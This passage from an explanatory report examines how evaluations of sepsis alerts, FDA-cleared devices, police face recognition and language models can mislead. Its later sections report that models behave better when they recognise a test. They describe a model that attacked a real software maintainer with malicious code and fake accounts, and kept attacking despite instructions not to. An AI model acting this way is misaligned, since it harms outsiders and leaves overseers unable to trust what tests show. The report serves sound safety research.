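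Epic began work on a new version in February 2021, a few months before the study came out, and released it in 2022. *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reported that the company had also adopted the international consensus definition of sepsis. Hospitals can now retrain the model on their own past patients before they use it.

Independent tests of the new version are much more favourable. Dutta and colleagues cite a 2025 evaluation by Currey and Tarabichi in an emergency department, where the AUC was 0.90, compared with 0.77 for the original. Wong and colleagues then followed 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems that had retrained the model. The new version beat the old one at all of them, and its AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when they counted just the predictions made before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis. To compare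 the sites, they set each threshold so that the model caught 60% of cases:

| Health system | AUC | Patients with sepsis | Threshold needed | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 4.1% | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 6.4% | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 3.5% | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth (Cleveland) | 0.92 | 1.8% | 35 | 20% |

Epic's own AUC for the new version, 0.83 to 0.86, now falls within the range that outsiders found. The hospitals still differ a great deal. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. A high AUC also doesn't guarantee that most alerts are right, because it doesn't account for how rare sepsis is. Of every 1,000 patients at MetroHealth, about 18 have sepsis, and the model catches 11 of them. It also falsely flags 39 (4%) of the 982 patients without sepsis.

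The 60% figure excludes patients who had no blood count in time. If they are treated as missed, the model catches only about 42% of cases at Michigan and 54% at Emory. Under the consensus definition, patients count as having sepsis only if doctors ordered cultures and antibiotics. The test therefore also leaves out patients whose sepsis nobody noticed, for whom an alert would be most valuable.

An alert can also prompt doctors to place the orders that later count as evidence of sepsis, which would make the model look more accurate than it is. Dutta and colleagues avoided this by running the model at nine Mass General Brigham hospitals without showing doctors its scores. The AUC was still 0.89, with a median warning time of 3.4 hours. It stayed high when they counted only predictions made before blood cultures and antibiotics, but fell to 0.75 when they counted only those made before the first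 lactate test. They nonetheless conclude that performance did not drop significantly before doctors recognised sepsis. That seems too generous, because a lactate test is often the first sign that a doctor is worried.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the new version at three Boston-area hospitals without retraining it. By the usual method, its AUC was 0.86, about the same as at the hospitals that had retrained it. Retraining may matter less than the new design, although the patients differ too much for a firm comparison.

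The usual method gives each patient a single score. In this study, that was the patient's highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients without sepsis, the highest of the whole stay. This method doesn't count false alarms earlier in a sepsis patient's stay. Patients without sepsis also typically left after 4.7 hours, while those with sepsis stayed for nearly seven days, so the model had little time to raise a false alarm about patients without sepsis. When Tuttle and colleagues checked every hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62 and only 4% of alerts were correct.

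That result may understate the model's performance. With similar time windows, Wong and colleagues found AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85 and Dutta and colleagues found 0.84. Tuttle and colleagues calculated a separate AUC for each hour of the stay and averaged them, so the model got no credit for sepsis mostly occurring early. But they also found that if a hospital silences repeat alerts for eight hours to spare its staff, an early false alarm can suppress a later correct one, and the AUC drops to 0.53.

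None of these studies shows whether the alerts save lives. Dutta and colleagues know of only one study that suggests they do. In that study, the odds of dying of sepsis in hospital fell by 44% after one hospital system introduced alerts from the original model. But the study identified sepsis from billing codes, so if the alerts led staff to diagnose more mild cases, the death rate among sepsis patients would have fallen even if nobody's treatment had improved.

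By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, according to Epic figures that Wong and colleagues report. More than 100 organisations were still using the original.

### Cleared devices and recalls

Many other medical AI tools reach hospitals with little clinical evidence. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears most AI devices through its 510(k) process, in which a manufacturer shows that a product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. The manufacturer usually doesn't have to run a new study on patients. If the older device also had little clinical testing, the new one can be cleared without much clinical evidence for either.

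*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) looked for trials of every AI device the FDA had authorised by December 2025. It linked only 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered trial, and only three to a trial whose main measure was a patient outcome, such as survival. The search relied on links in the FDA's summaries, so it may have missed other trials. Weaker evidence is more common. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) found that half of the devices it examined had a reported clinical study at the time of approval, usually one that used existing records. For a quarter, the documents stated that no clinical study had been done.

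Devices without such evidence seem to be recalled more often. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 cleared AI devices with the FDA's database of recalls, in which manufacturers correct or withdraw faulty products. Sixty devices (6.3%) had been recalled, 182 times in total. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of the recalls, and 43% of all recalls came within a year of clearance. After adjustment for company type, year of clearance and medical specialty, the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation as for the rest (confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). If 4% of devices with reported validation were recalled, for example, an odds ratio of 2.8 would mean that about 10% of the others were.

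The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm these numbers. A second team, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), later found a similar raw difference in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, but they used largely the same FDA list as the first, so their result is only partly independent confirmation. They counted 43 recalled devices among 903. Manufacturers had recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical study, 2.6% of those with one and 7.2% of those whose documents didn't make clear whether there was one.

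This correlation could arise even if clinical studies prevented no recalls. Manufacturers recalled 12.1% of the AI devices that included hardware but 2.1% of those that were pure software, probably because hardware has more parts that can fail. If hardware devices also tend to have fewer clinical studies, devices without studies will have more recalls for that reason alone. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for hardware, and the link became much weaker when Ren and colleagues did. For a typical hardware device with no reported problems, Ren and colleagues estimated a 4.9% chance of a recall within a year without a clinical study and 3.7% with one, but the ranges around the two estimates overlap almost entirely.

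Their adjustment may go too far, because they also controlled for problems that users and manufacturers had reported. If skipping a study leads to such problems, and the problems lead to recalls, controlling for them hides part of the harm. Neither team could adjust for how widely each device was used. People have many more chances to notice a fault in a device used in a thousand hospitals than in one used in ten. Wider use might also explain why publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices in Lee and colleagues' sample but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that pressure from investors to launch quickly may be to blame.

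A regulator can still treat a missing clinical study as a warning sign when deciding which devices to watch. But whether a study would have prevented a given recall depends on the fault. Testing in a clinic could well reveal that staff misunderstand a device's output, but it might not reveal that a part overheats after a year.

Recalls also depend on somebody noticing that a device has failed. Doctors who treat one patient at a time can't easily see that an alert misses two-thirds of sepsis cases. At Michigan, researchers had to compare scores and records from 38,455 hospital stays to show it. A low rate of recalls is therefore weak evidence that devices are accurate. Lee and colleagues propose that the FDA require manufacturers to test devices on new patients before clearance, or else grant clearances that expire unless the manufacturer supplies confirming data.

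## Face recognition: groups missing from the test data

Epic's accuracy figures did not carry over to other hospitals partly because hospitals treat different patients. A test can also include too few people from some groups, and a good average can then hide poor performance for those groups. Some of the clearest evidence comes from face recognition software, which scores how similar two photographed faces are. Police use it to search millions of stored photographs for an unknown suspect.

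Suppose a test contains 10,000 images, and 200 of them show people from one small group. The software gets 5% of that group's images wrong and 0.5% of the others. That makes 59 errors, so the overall error rate is 0.59%, barely more than the 0.5% it would be if the software worked equally well for everyone. Calculating the group's error rate separately reveals the problem, but 200 images are too few to measure it precisely. With 10 errors, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.4% to 9%.

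### Early tests by group

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) examined two collections of photographs that researchers used to test face analysis software. People with lighter skin made up 79.6% of one collection, IJB-A, and 86.2% of the other, Adience. Buolamwini and Gebru then assembled a more balanced set of photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. They used it to test three commercial programs that classify a face as male or female, which is a simpler task than recognising a person. The programs' error rates reached 34.7% for women with darker skin but never exceeded 0.8% for men with lighter skin.

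The 34.7% error rate was for IBM's program, which had an overall error rate of 12.1% on the new set. Only 4.4% of the people in IJB-A were women with darker skin. Weighted by the four groups' shares of IJB-A, the program's error rates would have averaged about 5%, so the choice of photographs alone could more than halve the apparent error rate.

In 2019 NIST published a much larger study of software that recognises individuals, covering 189 algorithms and 18 million photographs from US police, visa and border records. Such software can wrongly match photographs of two different people (a false match) or fail to match two photographs of the same person (a missed match). False-match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while missed-match rates often differed by a factor of less than three. In good-quality photographs, false matches were most common for West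 African, East African and East Asian people and least common for Eastern Europeans. Several algorithms developed in China did well on East Asian faces, which suggests that the faces used in training affect accuracy.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, objected in *The Critics Were Wrong* (2020) that the best algorithms had much smaller gaps between groups. It considered the 17 most accurate algorithms, each set to falsely match one in 10,000 pairs of white men. More than half made at most three false matches per 10,000 pairs for Black men, Asian men and white women. The objection is fair for anyone choosing new software, but many organisations keep using older products. The comparison also leaves out Black women, who had the highest false-match rate in a later British test.

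Even in leading systems, false-match rates can differ greatly between groups. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells face comparison software, cites a figure from the Federation of American Scientists. According to that figure, the top system as of March 2025 produced false matches 358 times as often for women from West Africa who were older than 65 as for men from Eastern Europe between 35 and 50. The ratio compares two extreme groups and doesn't measure how common false matches are. If the lower rate were one in ten million, the higher one would still be only about one in 28,000.

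### The UK police database

British police can search about 19 million photographs of people who have been held at police stations, and they make around 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). An officer submits a picture, perhaps from a security camera, and the software lists stored faces whose similarity scores are above a threshold. A trained operator and then an investigator must check the result and look for other evidence before acting on it.

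In December 2025 the Home office, the UK's interior ministry, published a test of this software, which is made by Cognitec. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the method. The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers, drawn from the police cadets and from agencies for actors and extras, to search a collection of about 180,000 police photographs. It ran 3,513 searches for volunteers who were in the collection, to see whether the software missed them. It ran a further 3,914 with the volunteer absent from the collection, so that any face scoring above the threshold was a false match.

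| Threshold | Missed matches, everyone | False matches, everyone | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 8.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 1.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 0.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 0.2% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

Breaking the results down by ethnicity alone hides the higher false-match rate among Black women. At a threshold of 0.80, the rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. The test included 60 Black women, so allowing for sampling error, their true rate is between roughly 5% and 15%.

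News reports and politicians have often repeated that false matches were about 100 times as common for some groups as for others. This ratio is very uncertain, because at a threshold of 0.80 the rate for white people reflects roughly one false match in the whole test. The ratio also depends heavily on the threshold. Lowering the threshold to 0.70 produced far more errors and widened the gap between the rates for Black and white women from 10 percentage points to 57. Yet the ratio alone would make 0.70 look fairer, because Black women had only about five times as many false matches as white women.

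The laboratory deliberately tested similar numbers of people from each group. In the police figures it cites, Black women made up only about 1% of those arrested. If the 401 volunteers had matched the mix of people arrested, only about four would have been Black women, and the overall false-match rate at 0.80 would have been about 0.6% instead of 2.7%. A test whose sample represented the people police arrest would therefore have been much more likely to miss the problem.

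### Who bears the error

A false match in a police search harms someone in the database, who may become a suspect because they look like the person in the security footage. A missed match mainly harms the victims of a crime that police then fail to solve. Lowering the match threshold helps police identify more offenders but also exposes more innocent people to suspicion.

The threshold also determines which groups are affected. False matches usually come from the same group as the person police are looking for. The laboratory calculated which groups the false top candidates would come from if the people searched for had the same demographic mix as people arrested. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women would be 1% of the people searched for but 9% of the false top candidates, while white men would be 69% of the people searched for and 29% of the false top candidates. At 0.90 there were no false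 matches, but the software missed 17% of Black men, compared with 1% of Asian men.

These rates may not hold in practice. The volunteers' photographs were mostly sharp and well framed, but inspectors later found officers submitting pictures that were blurred or showed several faces, which probably leads to more missed matches. The real database is also about 100 times as large as the test collection, so each search has more chances to find a lookalike, and false matches at a given threshold are probably more common than in the table. The gap between groups might narrow, however, since most of the extra faces probably belong to white men.

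### What police knew and what changed

Tests of general accuracy had earlier reassured police. *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023) explained that two forces using a different company's software knew from NIST's tests that their algorithm performed well. For the national database, the Home Office relied on human checks to catch the software's mistakes.

Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, reported that Home Office tests in 2022 had found more false matches for women than for men and differences between racial groups. The National Physical Laboratory's first findings reached the Home Office in March 2024, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2026). Police chiefs learned of them that September and raised the threshold for a match, but reversed the decision a month later after forces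 complained that they were getting fewer leads. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had heard about the bias only the week before.

The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. How many of the lost leads were useful is unclear. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7% of correct matches. If the same was true for police pictures, most of the lost leads were probably false. But a blurred picture of the right person also gets a low score, so police may have lost many correct leads too. To find out, they would have to record how many leads are correct at each threshold.

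The Home Office has refused to say which threshold police use. Its summary says that the bias occurs "in a limited set of circumstances" and that the operational setting has an over 99% chance of finding a person who is in the database. In the laboratory's results, that rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, which strongly suggests that police use a threshold in this range. At those thresholds, at least one search in ten for a Black woman outside the database returned a false match.

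Human checks could still have prevented most of the harm, but the laboratory didn't test them, and an inspection published in November 2026 found them unreliable. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises a report in the Guardian, some investigators didn't know that a match was only a lead. In a small number of cases, officers relied on matches so heavily that they took inappropriate action.

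Police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025. That is weak evidence that none occurred, because the inspectors also found that police did not always record their use of the software, as CaraComp notes. In March 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights asked the government how many mistaken arrests had followed face recognition searches. Its letter, *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), mentions allegations of wrongful arrests of men from ethnic minorities, including one after the test results came out.

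After the test, the Home Office bought a new algorithm and police reissued their guidance. Cognitec said its later versions had much less bias, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The police database used version 5.5, while the current version was 5.9. In November 2026, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* announced new legislation and an independent watchdog.

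### A replacement with no errors

The National Physical Laboratory tested the new algorithm, made by Idemia, on the same 401 people. *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports a range of thresholds at which the algorithm made no errors for any group. This is a large improvement, but it doesn't show that the error rates are zero. The laboratory identified the range from these same results, and the algorithm might make errors on new people at those thresholds. By the rule of three, 3,914 independent searches without a false match would rule out a false match rate above about 0.08%. But these searches weren't independent, because they involved only 401 people. If each of the 60 Black women counts as a single trial, the upper limit on the false match rate for Black women is about 5%. That limit is pessimistic, because several photographs of one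 person provide more information than one photograph.

Differences reappeared when the laboratory lowered the threshold until 5% of searches produced false matches. The rate was 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for white women. The laboratory did not find the differences among the six combinations of ethnicity and gender statistically significant (p = 0.068), so chance alone could plausibly have produced them.

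Under the laboratory's criteria, a system counts as fair if the differences between groups are not statistically significant. A system can therefore pass more easily when fewer people are tested, because only large differences are significant in a small sample. An evaluator could avoid this by setting the largest acceptable difference in advance and requiring the confidence interval for the difference to stay below it. The parliamentary committee raised a more immediate problem when it asked whether police had to keep the new algorithm at the settings that showed no significant bias.

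### Safety tests outside English

Safety tests of language models have a similar gap, because developers and researchers write most of them in English. A low rate of harmful answers in English doesn't mean the rate is low in Swahili. User complaints may not reveal a difference either. Bengio and colleagues estimate that fewer than 10% of people in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America use AI, so those regions may produce few reports even if the failure rate is high.

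In a joint exercise led by Singapore, members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government bodies, tested two openly available models in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts about topics such as privacy and violent crime. The strength of the models' safeguards varied with both the language and the type of harm, so results in one language did not reliably predict results in the others.

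The testers had both people and a language model grade the answers, and found that the model's reliability as a grader also varied between languages. This variation can reverse a comparison between languages. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful answers to 5% of English prompts and 8% of Telugu ones. If the automated grader flags 90% of the harmful answers in English but only half of those in Telugu, it will report rates of 4.5% for English and 4% for Telugu. A grader that flags harmless Telugu phrases as dangerous would instead overstate the Telugu rate. Telugu speakers can detect missed harmful answers by checking a random sample of the answers that the grader passed. In this example, 400 such answers would contain about 17 harmful ones.

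### When groups become too small

Dividing people into smaller and smaller groups eventually leaves too little data in each. Splitting the 60 Black women in the police test into four age bands would leave about 15 per band. The laboratory gave no separate results for the 24 volunteers of mixed or other ethnicity. Its "Asian" category combined people of Indian, Pakistani, Bangladeshi and other Asian backgrounds, so the results can't show whether East Asian people had the high false-match rate that NIST found.

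Comparing more groups also makes it more likely that some differences will appear by chance. If an evaluator makes 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5% significance level and no real differences exist, the chance of finding at least one statistically significant difference is 64%. The laboratory did not correct for this. With a strict correction for its six main comparisons of false-match rates, the differences by ethnicity would remain significant, but the overall difference between women and men (p = 0.025) would not.

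Evaluators can oversample small groups, which means deliberately collecting more data on them than their share of the population would provide. In the 10,000-image example, increasing the group's images from 200 to 800 would narrow the interval around a 5% error rate to roughly 3.6% to 6.7%. The evaluator then gives the group its true 2% weight when calculating the overall error rate. The police test used this approach. Finding 60 Black women in a random sample of people arrested would have required about 6,000 volunteers.

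Where more data are unavailable, an evaluator can pool information across groups. One method is to add k imaginary images to the group's data and give them the average error rate m. If the group really had x errors in n images, its estimated error rate becomes

(x + k × m) / (n + k)

With two errors in 20 images, the group's own error rate is 10%. If the average is 2% and k is 100, the pooled estimate is 3.3%. The evaluator chooses k by looking at how much the larger groups differ. The more they differ, the less well the average predicts a new group's rate, and the smaller k should be. Pooling prevents a few unlucky errors from causing alarm, but it also pulls the estimate for a group with a real problem toward the average.

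A range of plausible rates would at least show readers how little the evaluator knows, but many evaluators don't report one. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed fairness tests of hiring software and found that 75% of the results had no estimate of variability.

The police test also shows that pooling can fail badly. At a threshold of 0.80, the false-match rate was 0% for white men, 0.1% for white women, 0.4% for Black men and 9.9% for Black women. An evaluator with no data on Black women might have added the differences by sex and race and predicted a rate of about 0.5% for them.

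## Rare misbehaviour in language models: small tests and very large use

A test of a language model can miss a kind of behaviour because users will send far more prompts than the testers did. Safety tests typically contain hundreds or thousands of prompts, while the most popular models answer billions a day. If a model gives dangerous instructions in response to one prompt in a million, a test of 1,000 prompts has a 0.1% chance of catching this. At a billion prompts a day, it will happen about 1,000 times a day. By the rule of three, testers would need about three million prompts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

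### Forecasting from near misses

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to predict rare misbehaviour from a small test. Most of them worked at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Their method relies on near misses. A model's answers vary, so a prompt that it refuses in one test may get a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries. An ordinary test gives that prompt the same "pass" as one that never gets a harmful answer.

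The first step is to estimate each test prompt's elicitation probability, p, the chance that an answer shows the unwanted behaviour. Testers can sample many answers and count how many show it. If they are interested in one particular sentence, they can calculate its probability directly from the probabilities the model assigns to each word.

The second step is to look at the highest of these probabilities. In a test of 1,000 prompts, the highest indicates the level that about one prompt in 1,000 reaches, and the tenth highest the level that about one in 100 reaches. As users send more prompts, the highest probability among them rises.

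The third step uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the size of a hundred-year flood from a few decades of records. Jones and colleagues convert each probability into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. For many kinds of data, the highest scores lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of prompts:

−ln n = a × ψ + b

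Here ψ is the score that one prompt in n exceeds, and a is negative. Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. They then extend the line to the number of prompts expected after release and convert the score at that point back into a probability, p = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

In practice, −ln p shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose one test prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.1%. Then −ln p has fallen by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If it falls by another quarter at each further step, the probability reaches 0.6% for one prompt in 10,000, 2% for one in 100,000 and 5% for one in a million. So even if the model refused almost every time in the test, the forecast is that the worst of a million prompts would succeed about one time in 20.

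Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written prompts for each. From tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of the top ten, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the true value 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the main method. Underestimates matter most for safety because they give developers false confidence.

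They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer in a whole deployment of up to 500,000 prompts. This chance can be high even if the model almost always refuses each prompt. If each of 500,000 prompts had a one in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one would be over 99%.

A second experiment studied misbehaviour without an attacker. Companies often give a model standing instructions, for example to act as a sales or health assistant, and some instructions might make it behave badly. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 such instructions and asked the model multiple-choice questions on topics such as avoiding shutdown. The forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average. The average error was 14 points for questions where no instructions in the test had made the bad choice the more likely one, which are the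 cases where a developer most needs a forecast.

The forecasts covered at most about 1,000 times as many prompts as the test. Going from 1,000 prompts to a billion would mean extending the line by a factor of a million, and nobody has checked whether it stays straight that far. Jones and colleagues expect it to, but they acknowledge that a small test may contain nothing from the extreme tail. If a few unusual prompts trigger misbehaviour for a different reason from all the others, they can't be detected from the top ten scores in the test.

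The method also assumes that the test prompts come from the same distribution as users' future prompts. Jones and colleagues point out that attackers adapt to a model and that people find new uses for it. When the two distributions differ, the forecast can be precise but wrong, as with the pharmacy's 100,000 well-spelled questions.

### When a model recognises the test

A model may also detect that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. Forecasting from near misses does not correct for this. If a model refuses more firmly whenever a prompt looks like a test, every elicitation probability measured in the test is too low, and so is the line fitted to them.

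One way to measure evaluation awareness is to show a model a finished conversation and ask whether it came from a test. Another is to search the reasoning the model writes before answering for remarks about being tested. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used both methods on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They also counted how often the model reasoned about how someone would check or grade its work.

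| Source of the conversations | Identified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions a test of its alignment | Reasoning about checks or grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Tests for scheming (covertly pursuing its own aims) | 99.99% | 26.8% | 62% |
| Tests for reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task) | 100% | 1.2% | 76% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding benchmark | 100% | 0% | 29% |

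Alignment here means that a model reliably acts as its developers intend. In the reward-hacking tests, GPT-5.2 could identify the test 100% of the time when asked, but it mentioned an alignment test in only 1.2% of its own reasoning. Searching for such remarks may therefore miss many cases in which a model can recognise a test. The 100% figure probably overstates awareness, because a model busy with a task may never check whether it is being tested. Many of the cues that revealed the tests were crude, such as exam-style wording, and testers could remove some of them.

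Models' awareness of being tested has already affected what developers can report. The system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, the safety report that Anthropic published with the model, omits the full results of one group of tests. Anthropic explained, in a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, that Haiku had often remarked on being tested, so the company did not trust the results to represent the model's behaviour in real extreme situations. Upstox reported that Anthropic had found a "moderate effect" in Claude Opus 4.6, which generally complied better with safety expectations when it suspected a test. Anthropic nonetheless argued that it was not missing important problems, partly because it also examined the model's internal workings and its behaviour in pilot use.

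The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was more cautious about two other Claude models. Neither spontaneously sabotaged safety research in AISI's tests, but AISI could not rule out that the models had detected the evaluation and behaved differently because of it.

The models in these examples may all look safer than they are. A model may also look more dangerous than it is, if it does things it would avoid in reality because it believes its surroundings are fake. Evaluators therefore have to ask what kind of test the model thinks it is in.

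### The UK replay study

In July 2026 AISI had several models attempt a hacking challenge, with internet access and with some safety filters turned off. In 10 of the 122 runs described in AISI's *Incident Report*, a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), its model Claude Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. In its reasoning, the model treated the maintainer as part of the exercise. AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted.

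AISI's researchers then replayed that case in a simulation with no internet connection (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*). They stopped the record just before the model submitted the code, added up to 16 clarifications to its notes, and let it continue. One clarification was that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. Mythos 5 kept attacking in every run, even with all 16 clarifications. When the researchers added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs. A later model, Claude Opus 5.5, never continued the attack.

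The researchers also asked Mythos 5 directly about the situation. When its notes contained enough clarifications, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person, but it still attacked when it resumed the task. A question-based safety test would have greatly overestimated its safety. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their multiple-choice questions have the same weakness.

To find out whether the incident was a one-off, AISI built 100 simulated hacking challenges and ran eight models several times on each. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

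| Model | Developer | Runs | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 200 | 8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 300 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 500 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 500 | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 300 | 32% |

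The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because most of its runs hit a length limit before finishing. The two zeros don't show that the true rates are zero, especially since the runs repeated the same 100 scenarios.

The three Claude models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less often. They also suspected much more often that the challenge was an alignment test, which Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of its runs. Anthropic's training may have made the newer models safer, or they may hold back only when they recognise this kind of test. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that they can't confidently attribute the drop to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the cause.

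For test awareness alone to explain the drop from Mythos 5's 60% attack rate to Opus 5's 1%, Opus 5 would have to recognise the test in about 98% of runs. This assumes that it never attacks when it recognises the test and otherwise attacks as often as Mythos 5. Such a high recognition rate isn't impossible, since GPT-5.2, when asked, identified at least 98.9% of conversations from every type of traditional test. A mixture of better training and greater awareness seems more likely than either alone.

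When the newer Claude models held back, they mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task, while Mythos 5 mostly cited practical obstacles. The newer models' reasons suggest better judgement, but a model that suspected an alignment test might give the same ones. Comparing only the runs in which a model never mentioned a test isn't enough, since it may have recognised the test without saying so. To rule this out, evaluators would need scenarios that the newer models can't tell from real work.

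GPT-6 Astra's 32% attack rate in AISI's test may overstate what it would do on the real internet. In 89% of its runs, it correctly stated that the results from its software tools were fabricated, so it may have attacked because it thought nobody could be hurt. Astra attacked more than four times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol in that test. But when OpenAI ran its own simulation on more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its coding tool, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. Both results can be right, because ordinary programming gives a model much less reason to attack anyone than a hacking challenge in which its earlier attempts have failed.

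Anthropic had a similar problem when it simulated a different incident involving Mythos 5. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did harm much less often than Mythos 5, and only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. Because they were right about this, Anthropic was cautious about applying the results to the real world.

Evaluators should still not ignore an attack because the model thought it was in a simulation. In July, Mythos 5 thought it was in one while targeting a real person. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI measurement in which models showed signs of this belief in 0.76% of the company's internal use. They recommend that evaluators count such behaviour as important evidence of a fault.

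### Testing on real conversations

Developers can make a test resemble real use by building it from past conversations with users. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI take conversations that users had with an earlier model, remove identifying details and cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message. The new model then writes the next answer. Another model grades the answers for known kinds of misbehaviour and looks for new kinds. The share of bad answers is the forecast of how often the new model will misbehave in use, and the researchers can check it against real conversations after release.

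This largely removes the signs of a test. GPT-5.2 identified 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones. In its reasoning, it mentioned an alignment test in 0.007% of simulated conversations and 0.018% of real ones, which is a less close match, though both rates were tiny.

Williams and colleagues evaluated the method on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour and fixed the forecasts before looking at the real rates. They also made retrospective forecasts for earlier models. Where a rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more between models, they compared the method with OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before. The new method correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases, while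 the usual tests did so in seven, about as many as expected from guessing. With only 13 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the new method's accuracy is wide, from about 64% to nearly 100%.

Most of the forecast rates were within a factor of two to five of the real ones. For GPT-5.4, however, the method was no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It came closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Many rates had barely changed, which made the simple assumption hard to beat. The method was closer for eight of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. It is therefore most useful to a developer when a new model behaves differently from the last one, which is also when a wrong rating would do the most damage.

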